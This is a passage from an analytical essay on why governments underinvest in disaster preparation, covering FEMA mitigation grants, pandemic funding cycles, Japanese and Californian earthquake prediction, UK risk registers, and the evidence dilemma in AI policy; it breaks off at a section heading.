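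### Separate budgets for relief and preparation

Budget rules give relief a further advantage. After a large disaster, the US Congress usually provides relief through a supplemental appropriation designated as emergency spending. This designation exempts the relief from the normal budget limits, so legislators don't have to cut another programme to pay for it. Preparation more often depends on the regular budget, where it competes every year with programmes whose benefits are immediate.

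Preparation must also meet a stricter test than disaster relief. According to GAO, the congressional auditor, FEMA can fund only cost-effective mitigation projects, and it generally requires applicants to show cost-effectiveness with a benefit-cost analysis. Communities seeking relief to repair damaged buildings don't first have to show that the benefits will exceed the costs.

The prospect of federal relief also gives towns less reason to prepare. Suppose a town could spend $1 million on flood protection that would avert $3 million of expected repairs to public buildings. If the federal government will pay for 75% of those repairs, the usual minimum after a declared disaster, the town saves only $750,000. It has a financial reason to refuse, even though the country would gain $2 million. A federal grant covering 75% of the flood protection would reverse that incentive, because the town would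 then pay $250,000 to save $750,000.

This disincentive has probably grown. In Healy and Malhotra's data, federal relief rose from 11 cents per dollar of disaster damage before the 1988 election to 59 cents before the 2004 election. There is less evidence on how much the disincentive changes behaviour. Healy and Malhotra cite research showing that relief often makes up for inadequate insurance, and that only 20% to 27% of households in high-risk flood areas had flood insurance between 1992 and 1997. But people also go without insurance for other reasons, such as underestimating the risk.

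### The cancellation of BRIC

FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme (BRIC) offered the kind of grant that can change a town's decision about whether to prepare. It was the largest competitive source of US funding for reducing damage before disasters, and made more than $4.6 billion available for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026). Part of its money came from a set-aside in the Disaster Relief Fund, so it had some protection from the yearly competition for funds.

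FEMA ended the programme on 4 April 2025 despite that protection. In its press release, it called BRIC wasteful and politicised and said that ending it would return the agency to its core mission. A group of states sued in July, and on 11 December a federal judge ruled the termination unlawful and ordered FEMA to restore the programme. When FEMA did not comply, the states went back to court. On 25 March 2026, less than three weeks after a further order, FEMA opened applications for $1 billion, as Aoun Angueira (2026) reported in *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program*. A week earlier, FEMA (2026) had said that it would fully resume support for existing awards and applications once a lapse in appropriations ended.

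FEMA awarded no BRIC grants from April 2025 to March 2026, according to a GAO report summarised in Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026). It had money for them. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported a balance of $5.08 billion set aside for BRIC. From April to December 2025, FEMA's other mitigation programmes also approved no new funding except for projects that Congress had earmarked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025*.

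BRIC was slow even before it was cancelled. By March 2025, FEMA had awarded 1,245 grants worth about $2.5 billion, but it had paid out only $62 million and closed only 37 grants. FEMA took a median of seven to nine months to review an application and award the money, and 700 more applications, for about $2.2 billion, were waiting for a decision. After five years, BRIC had very little finished work for voters to see or politicians to point to. That may have made it easier to cancel, although FEMA gave other reasons and there is no direct evidence that electoral calculations played a part.

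The cancellation created identifiable losers, which is unusual when preparation is cut. Maryland stood to lose more than $80 million, including money for flood protection in Crisfield and South Baltimore, and Arizona had 25 selected projects worth $9.8 million. The attorneys general of both states publicised these sums. Local officials have a reason to defend a grant once it is tied to a specific place and amount.

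The court could restore the programme, but communities had already lost a year. Brey (2026), in *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear*, described communities scrambling to scale back projects they had planned for years. In July, more than 24 states sued over election and immigration conditions on FEMA and homeland security grants (FireRescue1, *Over 24 states sue Trump administration over conditions on disaster funding, grants*, 2026).

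*FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by November FEMA was offering $400 million to reduce flooding and had awarded nearly $900 million for recovery and mitigation, while shifting responsibility to local governments. If that shift reduces federal grants for preparation more than it reduces relief, towns will again have to decide whether to pay $1 million to save themselves $750,000.

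## Why does preparation surge after a disaster and then fade?

Electoral incentives and budget rules help explain why institutions spend too little on preparation, but they change slowly. Spending often jumps after a disaster and then falls back over several years, even though the hazard rate has barely changed. Much of this pattern probably arises because people learn about rare events mainly from their own recent experience.

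If a disaster has a 1% chance of occurring each year, 74% of officials with 30-year careers will never experience one, so the rate they observe is zero. An official who experiences one disaster observes a rate of 3.3% a year, more than three times the true rate. No official can observe the true rate over 30 years, because that would require 0.3 disasters. Most officials therefore learn from experience to worry too little, until a disaster occurs and everyone in the region starts to worry too much at the same time.

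### Learning from a small sample

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed how this works in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds and payoffs. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked, seeing one outcome per click, before making a choice that counted.

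In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. The students who clicked also gave the rare outcome too little weight when it was a prize. Offered a certain gain of 3 points or a 10% chance of winning 32, only 20% of them gambled, compared with 48% of those who read the odds.

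The students typically stopped after about 15 clicks, seven or eight per button. There is a 48% chance that a 10% outcome won't appear in seven clicks, so many students had probably never seen the large loss they were risking. They also gave more weight to later clicks than to earlier ones. The students could have kept clicking to learn more, but an official waiting for an earthquake can't. But officials usually have a hazard map as well as their memory of past events, and the experiment did not test people who had both.

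### Insurance after floods and earthquakes

People show the same habit outside the laboratory when they buy insurance. The economist Justin Gallagher, in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), tracked flood insurance in communities across the United States. The number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a large regional flood, then declined steadily until the effect disappeared after about nine years.

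Homeowners who accept federal aid after a flood often have to buy insurance, which could account for part of the rise in sales. But sales also rose about a third as much in dry communities that shared a television market with a flooded one, where people had only seen the flood on the news.

Some reaction to a flood is sensible. Suppose a homeowner has a record of one flood in 100 years, and then another flood comes. The best estimate of the annual risk rises from 1% to about 2%, and after nine years without a flood it is still 1.8%. If the homeowner remembered only the last ten years, the estimate would jump from 0% to 10%, then return to 0% once the flood was more than ten years old. The pattern in Gallagher's data is closer to this second case. Gallagher concluded that a learning model fits the data best if it allows for people forgetting past floods or never hearing of them.

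A short-lived reaction may also explain why Bechtel and Mannino found no extra demand for preparation among people who had lived through a disaster. For many of their respondents, the disaster may have happened too long ago to still affect that demand.

Earthquake insurance coverage in California fell further, though the cause is less clear. The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in January 1994 and cost insurers more than $12 billion. The share of Californians with home insurance who also had earthquake cover fell from about 33% in 1996 to about 12% a decade later. The earthquake risk hadn't fallen, but the insurance had become worse. State law required companies that sold home insurance to offer earthquake cover too, and after Northridge most of them restricted sales of both. The state then created the California Earthquake Authority, whose basic policy had a 15% deductible and covered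 few of a homeowner's possessions. Fading memory and a poorer product both discouraged buyers, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. Gallagher's evidence is stronger on this point because the federal government sets flood insurance prices nationally.

Organisations can keep records longer than people remember an event, but someone still has to act on those records. If 15% of an agency's staff leave each year, only about 20% of those who worked through a disaster will still be there ten years later.

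### Four outbreaks

Public health experts call this pattern the cycle of panic and neglect. *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect*, a 2025 editorial in a *Lancet* regional journal, describes it as "ramping up efforts during outbreaks and then withdrawing resources" once the threat subsides.

Scientists' attention also surges after a disaster and then fades. *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) counted papers on four diseases and found that output usually peaked within about two years of an outbreak. Papers on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, peaked at 716 in 2004 and then declined for 15 years. Papers on the H1N1 influenza behind the 2009 pandemic reached about 2,200 in 2011. Ebola research grew until 2016, following the West African epidemic, and then declined, even after another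 large outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. The West African epidemic had led to cases in Britain and the United States, which may be why it attracted so much more research.

Some of this decline was reasonable, since SARS disappeared after 2004. But research on one coronavirus is useful against others, and scientists had largely lost interest in coronaviruses well before Covid-19.

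International funding to prepare for epidemics and respond to them followed a similar course. It rose from $0.18 billion in 2013 to $1.01 billion in 2015, then fell to $0.48 billion in 2017, according to estimates cited in *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Micah, Bhangdia and colleagues, 2023). The 2015 figure includes relief for the Ebola epidemic, so it exaggerates the surge in preparation. Funding in 2017 was still more than two and a half times its 2013 level, whereas flood insurance in Gallagher's data fell all the way back.

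The United States let some of its preparations lapse between outbreaks. The federal government distributed more than 85 million N95 respirators during the 2009 pandemic and did not replace them, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. Congress had allocated $1 billion to the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to help countries detect and contain outbreaks, but funding for global health security fell by half in 2019.

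Funding for the Hospital Preparedness Program, the only federal source of money for preparing the health care system for emergencies, declined for longer. The program began after the attacks of September 2001. Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020) found in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* that its budget shrank from 2003 to 2018. Neither the 2009 pandemic nor the West African epidemic reversed the decline, so outbreaks do not always revive every kind of preparation.

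Covid-19 brought far more money, but nearly all of it was for relief. In 2020 and 2021, donors gave poorer countries $37.8 billion for the health response and $1.8 billion for preparing for future pandemics. The second sum was about 6% of what a panel of experts convened by the G20 had recommended, which was $15 billion a year. Micah and colleagues give the share as 12.2%, but they compare two years of spending with one year of the recommended amount. By the end of 2023, health support for Covid-19 had reached $91.6 billion, according to *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024). That would have paid for about nine years of preparation at the roughly $10 billion a year the paper estimates is needed.

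### The position in late 2026

The World Health Organization and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018 to check independently whether the world was preparing for health emergencies. Its last report came out in May 2026, and its mandate ends this year. According to the board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the world is no safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago, and aid has fallen to levels not seen since 2009. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for Covid-19 vaccines.

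The Board asked governments to create a permanent monitor in its place. Another body that tracks preparation, the secretariat of the 100 Days Mission, is also due to close when its mandate ends in 2027. The Mission's goal is to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of detecting a pandemic threat. The secretariat's latest review found that investment in research on these products kept falling through 2024, as Cullinan (2026) reported in *Geopolitical Risk is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness*.

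The main new source of international money is the Pandemic Fund, which began in 2022 and pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries. By June 2026, 28 contributors had pledged nearly $3 billion in total, and the fund had awarded $1.4 billion in grants (Pandemic Fund, 2026). The G20 panel had wanted it to raise $10 billion every year. Countries have asked for more than six times the money available.

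Pledges to the fund seem hardly to have grown since May 2025. The Independent Panel's *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025) reports that the fund had then raised about $2 billion and had pledges for another $1 billion, two-thirds of it from the United States. The fund advertises a portfolio of $11.5 billion, but most of that comes from recipient countries and other donors, who might have spent some of it anyway.

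WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but no country can sign it until the members finish an annex. Under the annex, countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and receive some of the resulting vaccines and treatments. Talks have stalled, and the next attempt is due in May 2027.

World leaders were supposed to approve a non-binding declaration on pandemics by consensus at the United Nations on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few other countries objected. The General Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

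Memory of Covid-19 was visibly fading at the September meeting. ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026) reports that wars and artificial intelligence had taken over the leaders' attention, although Ebola was spreading in Congo at the time. "Sometimes it is easier to pretend that it never happened," the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said of Covid-19.

But forgetting explains only part of the retreat. France, Germany and the United Kingdom are cutting their total aid by between a third and 45%, ISGlobal (2026) reports, so health aid would probably have fallen even if everyone remembered 2020 vividly. Countries at the UN also had conflicting interests. The European Union objected to language supporting compulsory licensing, which lets a country make a patented medicine without the owner's consent, and Italy feared for national sovereignty, as Fletcher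 (2026) reported in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*. The United States and Argentina had not forgotten the pandemic either, since both governments cited the mishandling of Covid-19 when they decided to leave WHO.

### The preparedness paradox

Success can also make preparation look unnecessary, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. If a programme stops outbreaks from becoming pandemics, the public sees the cost and a run of uneventful years, and may conclude that the threat was never serious.

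Suppose a surveillance programme halves the annual chance of a pandemic from 2% to 1%, which would be an extraordinary achievement. The chance of going 20 years without a pandemic would rise from 67% to 82%. Such a run is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the programme works as if it does nothing, and a finance minister who began with 50% confidence in the programme should end with 55%. Twenty years without a pandemic is far too little evidence for a critic to call the programme a waste or for a supporter to credit it with preventing one.

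In the best-known example, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars before 1 January 2000 correcting software that stored years as two digits. Few systems failed, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was always small. Countries that spent much less also had few serious failures. This supports the view that the danger was small, although those countries often relied on fewer computers and on software that others had corrected.

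Preparations that reduce the damage from an event without preventing it are easier to judge, because prepared places can be compared with unprepared ones when the event happens. Covid-19 allowed such a comparison, and Micah and colleagues cite research in which traditional measures of pandemic preparedness were not associated with how well countries did. Either the measures or some of the preparations were therefore poor. The paradox can protect bad programmes as well as threaten good ones, since anyone can claim to have prevented a disaster that didn't happen.

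### The case against spending more

In November 2025, the G20 High Level Independent Panel repeated its call for money to prepare for pandemics. It wrote in *Closing the Deal* (2025) that the world had become "distracted" from preparing for the next one, and that funding had fallen far short of the $15 billion a year recommended in 2021. The panel put the expected losses from future pandemics at more than $700 billion a year.

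REPPARE, a research group at the University of Leeds, disputes the figures behind this appeal. The Brownstone Institute, a US think tank that opposed Covid-19 lockdowns, funded the group's work. This funding is a reason to check the group's arguments carefully, but some of them hold up well.

von Agris, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Deal?*, begin with the claim that outbreaks are becoming more frequent. Gene sequencing and rapid tests now identify outbreaks that doctors in the 1960s would have missed. In 1980, technologically advanced countries recorded the most outbreaks, and sub-Saharan Africa caught up only later. It is unlikely that North America was really more prone to outbreaks than Africa, so the records probably reflect where the laboratories were. The same objection applies to the Monitoring Board's statement that outbreaks are becoming more frequent.

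The $700 billion figure is also open to question. It comes from a study by Glennerster and colleagues, based on epidemic records compiled by Marani and colleagues. The records it used end in 1945, before antibiotics were in wide use. The study values every life lost at $1.3 million, although Covid-19 mostly killed old people in rich countries. It also counts economic losses that von Agris and colleagues attribute to lockdowns more than to the virus. This last objection is weaker, because a forecast of losses has to include what governments are likely to do, even if it would be a mistake.

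The group's estimate of the danger is too low. It calculates that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of about 19,000 people a year in the half-century before Covid-19, adjusted to today's population. Malaria kills more than 600,000 a year and tuberculosis 1.2 million. But 19,000 deaths a year for 50 years is 950,000, fewer than the group attributes to the 1968–69 influenza pandemic alone. The period therefore seems to start after that pandemic and end just before Covid-19. Hertwig's students made the same mistake when they stopped clicking before the large loss appeared.

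Adding the 7.5 million to 12.5 million Covid-19 deaths that von Agris and colleagues cite would raise the average to roughly 150,000 to 250,000 deaths a year over 55 years. That is still well below malaria's toll, so their argument that pandemic spending could divert money from more urgent diseases remains reasonable. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the 1918 influenza. Its 50 million deaths, spread over a century and adjusted for population growth, would add about two million a year. Von Agris and colleagues reply that bacterial infections caused many of those deaths, which antibiotics would now prevent.

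Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on both the expected losses and the share of them it prevents. If pandemics cost $700 billion a year on average, spending $15 billion a year pays for itself if it prevents just over 2% of the losses. If the true cost is a tenth of that, the spending has to prevent 21%. That might be achievable, but the evidence from Covid-19 doesn't show that it is.

This criticism doesn't cast doubt on the surge and decline in funding, which are visible in spending records and don't depend on any estimate of risk. The claim that pandemics are becoming more frequent is much less certain, and so is the size of the funding gap. Calling the quiet years "neglect" is partly a judgement about the value of preparation.

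Even so, some of the waste is clear even if the right budget is unknown. If the yearly chance of an outbreak is roughly constant, a level of preparation that was worth paying for just after an outbreak is usually still worth paying for five years later. Before the 2009 pandemic, the US government thought a large stock of respirators was worth having. Unless the pandemic showed that respirators were useless, the government had the same reason to restock them afterwards.

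## Why do planners wait for a better forecast?

Some preparation lapses because people forget the last disaster, but planners also postpone preparation deliberately, hoping scientists will soon know more about when or where the next one will strike. A good forecast would let them prepare one region instead of a whole country, and stay on alert for three days instead of 30 years.

Planners may want a forecast even when they know it is bad. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, repeat a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who forecast weather for the US military in the Second World War. Arrow's colleagues found that their month-ahead forecasts were no better than chance, and asked to stop making them. The reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

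### A law built on prediction

In 1969, the seismologist Kiyoo Mogi pointed out that strain was building in Tokai, a densely populated coastal region between Tokyo and Osaka where the fault had last ruptured in 1854. In 1976, another seismologist, Katsuhiko Ishibashi, proposed that a magnitude 8 earthquake could strike beneath the region. The press coverage alarmed residents, and in 1978 Japan passed a law to prepare for the Tokai earthquake by predicting it.

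*Two grave issues concerning the expected Tokai Earthquake* (Mogi, 2004) explains how the earthquake warning system was meant to work. Instruments across the region sent readings to the Japan Meteorological Agency. If the readings looked abnormal, a committee of experts would decide whether an earthquake was imminent. The agency would pass that judgement to the prime minister, who would consult the cabinet and issue a warning. Trains and expressway traffic would stop, banks and department stores would close, and schools would send children home. Mogi compared these measures to martial law and doubted that the country could tolerate them for more than a few days.

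The plan depended on clear warning signs, and Mogi knew of very few earthquakes that had been preceded by any. There was also no reliable record of an earthquake confined to Tokai, so nobody knew what signs to expect from one. In the earlier example, waiting was better only if the chance of a timely warning was above about 64%, and nobody had evidence that the chance in Tokai was that high.

The law also made no allowance for doubtful readings. If the signs were weak, the committee could either recommend shutting down the region, probably for nothing, or keep quiet and risk an earthquake without warning. In 1987, Mogi proposed an intermediate warning, under which trains would slow and banks would stay open. He became the committee's chairman in 1991, made no progress on the proposal, and resigned in 1996.

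The forecast did lead to some ordinary preparation in Tokai. Shizuoka Prefecture, which covers much of the region, invested ¥2.4 trillion in disaster prevention between 1979 and 2017, or about ¥60 billion a year, according to Osaki's *Despite risk from the 'Big One'*. This included work on schools and hospitals, and a stronger hospital is useful in any earthquake, predicted or not. But the forecast did not keep a nuclear power station out of the danger zone. Plans for the Hamaoka plant began soon after a scientific committee singled out the region in 1970, and when Mogi wrote, four reactors were running near the centre of the expected rupture and a fifth was under construction.

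### Kobe and Tohoku

The next two great disasters struck outside Tokai. In January 1995, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake killed more than 6,400 people in and around Kobe, well to the west. Most victims died when older houses collapsed, while buildings that met the 1981 national code generally did much better. Strengthening older houses would have saved lives even if no one knew when or where an earthquake would strike.

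It is hard to prove that the prediction programme took money from making buildings safer. Japan did both, tightening its national building code three years after it passed the Tokai law. The programme probably did more harm by directing attention to one region. People in Kobe who saw the government watching Tokai for signs of a great earthquake could easily conclude that the danger was there.

In Tohoku, on the north-east coast, the forecast was too precise about size. Government experts gave a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi within 30 years. The earthquake of March 2011 had a magnitude of 9 and released about 150 times as much energy, as Stein and colleagues report. The experts had assumed that separate segments of the fault would not break together, but five did. The tsunami went over sea walls 10 metres high, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing.

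Earlier evidence had pointed to larger waves. Geologists had found deposits from a tsunami in 869, and old stone tablets in some villages warned people not to build below a certain height. Satellite measurements showed that the plates were storing more strain than the official model could explain. The mapmakers had not yet included this evidence in the national hazard map, which showed Tokai and two neighbouring zones to the south-west as the most dangerous places in Japan.

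The defences seem to have made some people less cautious. The $1.6 billion breakwater in the city of Kamaishi collapsed when the tsunami hit. Many of the 935 people who died there had time to evacuate after the warnings but stayed because they believed they were safe. A wall designed for the expected wave can therefore lead to deaths when a bigger wave comes, unless people also practise evacuating.

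The seismologist Robert Geller, a co-author of the paper by Stein and colleagues, wanted Japan to discard the hazard map. He pointed out that every earthquake since 1979 that had killed ten or more people had struck a place with a relatively low official probability. This is a rough test of the map, which showed the chance of strong shaking, as *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws* explains, whereas most of the victims in 2011 drowned. Low-probability places also cover much more of Japan than the three highlighted zones, so they will have some deadly earthquakes even if the map is right. Stein and colleagues more modestly recommend publishing the uncertainties and testing each map against a simple alternative, such as equal hazard across a region.

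### From prediction to advisories

The Japanese government was slow to give up on prediction. In July 2016, it still planned to extend the Tokai law to the whole Nankai Trough, a much longer fault zone with Tokai at one end, according to The Japan Times (2016). A government review then concluded that reliable short-term prediction was too difficult, and in 2017 the state "effectively froze" the effort (Government Technology), which had not produced an alarm in 39 years. The law was still in force that December, when a commentary in The Japan Times (2017) described the prediction system as operational.

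Japan replaced the all-or-nothing alarm with graded notices for the Nankai Trough. The notices are useful because large earthquakes there sometimes come in pairs. A public leaflet from Japan's Cabinet Office gives two examples. In 1854 the second earthquake followed about 32 hours after the first, and in the 1940s about two years after. After a very large earthquake on one part of the trough, people who could not outrun a tsunami would leave their homes for a week. A week would have been long enough in 1854, but not in the 1940s. After a smaller earthquake, the Japan Meteorological Agency issues an advisory that asks people to carry on as usual and check their preparations. This is close to what Mogi proposed in 1987.

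The first advisory came on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake at the western end of the trough. Official guidelines put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within the following week at about 0.4%. The current 30-year range of 60% to 90% implies a chance of 0.06% to 0.15% in an ordinary week, so the chance was roughly three to seven times its usual level but still very small. The week passed without a larger earthquake.

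Ohtani and Hayashi's *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* surveyed 2,800 people in seven prefectures soon afterwards who had all heard about the advisory. A quarter had done nothing in response. Only 5.5% had checked that their furniture was secure, and about as many had moved to a safer place to sleep, although the government recommends both.

The share of people who stored food had risen from 42% to 52% since a similar survey a year earlier, and the share who stored water had risen from 53% to 65%. The advisory may not explain the whole increase, because a deadly earthquake had struck the Noto Peninsula in January. Nearly three-quarters of respondents wanted the government to issue such advisories again, but for most precautions, the share who said they would take them next time had fallen.

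Advisories can't replace permanent preparation, even if people follow them perfectly. If the agency issued one every year, each with a 0.4% chance of a great earthquake in the following week, those weeks would account for only about 5% to 13% of the yearly risk. The first earthquake of a pair would usually come without warning.

New data have not made it easier to predict when the next Nankai megaquake will strike. In July 2026, a seabed study found that the part of the Nankai fault where the plates stick together was much more fluid than scientists had believed, which complicates forecasting, according to South China Morning Post's *Japan’s deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* (2026). On 8 November, an earthquake injured 24 people in and around Aichi Prefecture. News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* reports that an expert panel found no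 sign that the earthquake had raised the risk of a Nankai megaquake. Naoshi Hirata, the panel's chairman, asked people to prepare anyway.

### The earthquake that came 11 years late

The best-known American attempt to predict an earthquake was at Parkfield, a hamlet on California's San Andreas Fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of one every 22 years. In 1985, the US Geological Survey put the chance of another by 1993 at about 95%. Scientists installed instruments around the fault to record it, but the earthquake didn't happen until 28 September 2004.

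The 95% figure depended on treating the 1934 earthquake as an exception that had come about ten years early. The five gaps between earthquakes ranged from 12 to 32 years. Without that exception, a normal distribution with the same average and spread as the gaps gives only about a 75% chance of an earthquake by 1993. Even that estimate is uncertain, because it is based on only five gaps.

When the earthquake came, the instruments recorded the shaking near the fault in exceptional detail and showed that its strength varied greatly over short distances, which is useful to engineers everywhere. They also detected no clear warning sign in the days before the rupture, so scientists could no longer blame the absence of such signs on poor measurement. The failed forecast at Parkfield did much less harm than the one in Tokai, largely because Parkfield was a research project and California did not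 rely on it to protect its cities.

### Undated risks in official registers

Governments also use forecasts to decide which risks to plan for. The United Kingdom's National Security Risk Assessment ranks threats by likelihood and impact. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

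Officials can't assess every imaginable disaster, so some limit is reasonable. But the likelihood floor applies no matter how bad the event would be. The assessment would leave out an event that would kill all 69 million people in the UK if its yearly chance were just below the floor, even though its expected toll would be nearly 700 deaths a year.

The two-year horizon is a problem when preparation is slow. If a preparation takes five years, work has to start at least three years before the risk qualifies for the assessment. The horizon matters less for an old hazard with a steady rate, because the risk is much the same in any two-year period. It is least suitable for a new risk that is small now and growing.

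Risks that do qualify can still lead to bad plans. Influenza topped the UK's public risk register from 2008 to 2020. The ranking was defensible because influenza had caused all four pandemics that officials usually based their plans on, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. But the government made the mistake of building almost its entire pandemic plan around influenza. In its 2011 strategy, it assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths.

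The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, one caused by influenza. It found that the strategy was outdated and inflexible, and that the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Officials had given too little thought to measures to stop a disease from spreading, such as mass testing, contact tracing and restrictions on movement. Antiviral drugs for influenza did not work against the coronavirus, which people without symptoms could pass on.

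Officials had considered other new diseases, but expected them to be a much smaller problem. Despite the SARS epidemic of 2003, they estimated in the 2017 register that an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease would cause up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

Mengesha and colleagues write that the mismatch made the response ineffective, which slightly overstates the problem. For example, a draft law for an influenza pandemic became the basis of the emergency Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Legal powers could be adapted to a different virus more easily than drugs could. The Inquiry recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios, and some governments now also test which capabilities they would need across many crises.

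### Waiting for evidence about AI

Policymakers face a similar choice about AI. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, calls it the "evidence dilemma". As its second edition explained in February 2026, AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks and which safeguards work accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful measures, but one that waits may have no protection when a serious risk appears.

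Some of the evidence planners are waiting for may not arrive in time. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he argues that researchers can't expect to settle the basic disputes behind such estimates "until it's too late to change course".

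Reed's interview with Irving gives one reason. AI companies have plausible plans for keeping superintelligent systems under control, but all the evidence for those plans comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. A plan could pass every test on today's models and still fail on the first superintelligent one. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, but accepts that it could take 10 to 20.

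In the essay, Irving calls for a pause in AI development now. Uncertainty alone does not justify a pause, because a pause has large downsides and someone with a much lower estimate of the risk could reasonably reject it. The argument against waiting for certainty is easier to accept, because it applies equally to measures with small downsides.

Toby Ord's essay on AI timelines for Forethought describes two common mistakes, one of which is to treat uncertainty as permission to choose the most convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. The UK's two-year horizon makes the same mistake easy. On the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive within the horizon, while the expert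 panel's median date of 2050 for AGI is far outside it. An official could therefore include or exclude the risk by choosing which forecasters to believe.

The other mistake Ord describes is waiting for the uncertainty to go away. It probably won't until the change is under way, when only blunt, hurried measures will be left. If the forecasters who in November 2026 moved their predicted dates to 2027 are right, the improved forecast came too late for anything that takes two years to build.

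Military planners don't usually wait for agreement on a forecast. They may argue about the probability of a war over Taiwan, but they prepare for one because it is plausible and would be very serious. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating the early arrival of AGI the same way, by planning for it whatever its exact probability.

### Do early rules lock in mistakes?

The best case for waiting is that governments find it hard to undo a bad rule. In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change how it develops but don't know enough about its effects. By the time they do, the technology is so widespread that changing it is difficult and expensive. The dilemma gives planners a reason to wait, since early rules may be wrong, but also a reason to act before the technology spreads.

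The Tokai law is good evidence for the first point. Japan passed it during a period of optimism about earthquake prediction, two years after Ishibashi's proposal. In Mogi's account, the policy was then "virtually exempt from debate" simply because it was the basis of a law. Mogi proposed a milder warning, and the government took about 30 years to adopt something similar.

Waiting has helped in AI policy too. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, based its requirements mainly on a system's intended use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added such rules before passing the law. If they had passed the 2021 draft at once, the law would have had no specific rules for what became the most important systems.

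Ord gives the example of US export controls on advanced chips, which could help if transformative AI arrives soon. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response, and the controls may have backfired.

Waiting for a better forecast makes sense only if acting now carries a large enough risk of a mistake. Suppose a government can either adopt a rule now, with some chance that it is useless and impossible to change, or wait five years and know enough to get it right. At a hazard rate of 5% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the delay reduces the value of a good rule by 33%, so waiting is better only if the chance of a permanent mistake is above 33%. If the government has an even chance of correcting a bad rule after five years, the chance of an initial mistake has to be above 50%.

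| Hazard rate per year | Chance of an initial mistake above which waiting is better, if mistakes are permanent | The same, with an even chance of correction after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 31% |
| 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 48% | 65% |

These thresholds leave out the cost of complying with the rule, and they would be lower if a bad rule did active harm, as export controls might. But they are based on the assumption that five years of waiting will reveal the right answer. If Irving and Ord are correct that the main questions will stay open until the event, a government that waits gives up the protection and learns little.

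The argument is strongest against measures that depend on a particular forecast. The Tokai alarm was useful only if scientists could predict the earthquake, and export controls may be useful only if AI arrives early. Shizuoka's stronger schools and hospitals were worth having even though they were funded because of a forecast that was wrong. Their main fault was that too many were in one prefecture.

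Waiting also makes more sense for some problems than for others. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can adjust workforce policy as they observe job losses and changes in productivity. But they want contingency plans for the early arrival of AGI prepared in advance, along with agreed signs that would force a reassessment. One such sign is AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. A government that starts drafting its plan when it sees that sign may have very little time to finish.

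## What do false alarms do to the willingness to prepare?

Volcanoes usually give more warning than faults. Before most large eruptions, rising magma sets off small earthquakes, the ground swells and the escaping gases change. These signs show that an eruption has become more likely but not when it will happen, and they often fade without one. An official who acts on them therefore runs a large risk of a false alarm, meaning a warning or costly precaution that no event follows.

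### The cost-loss rule

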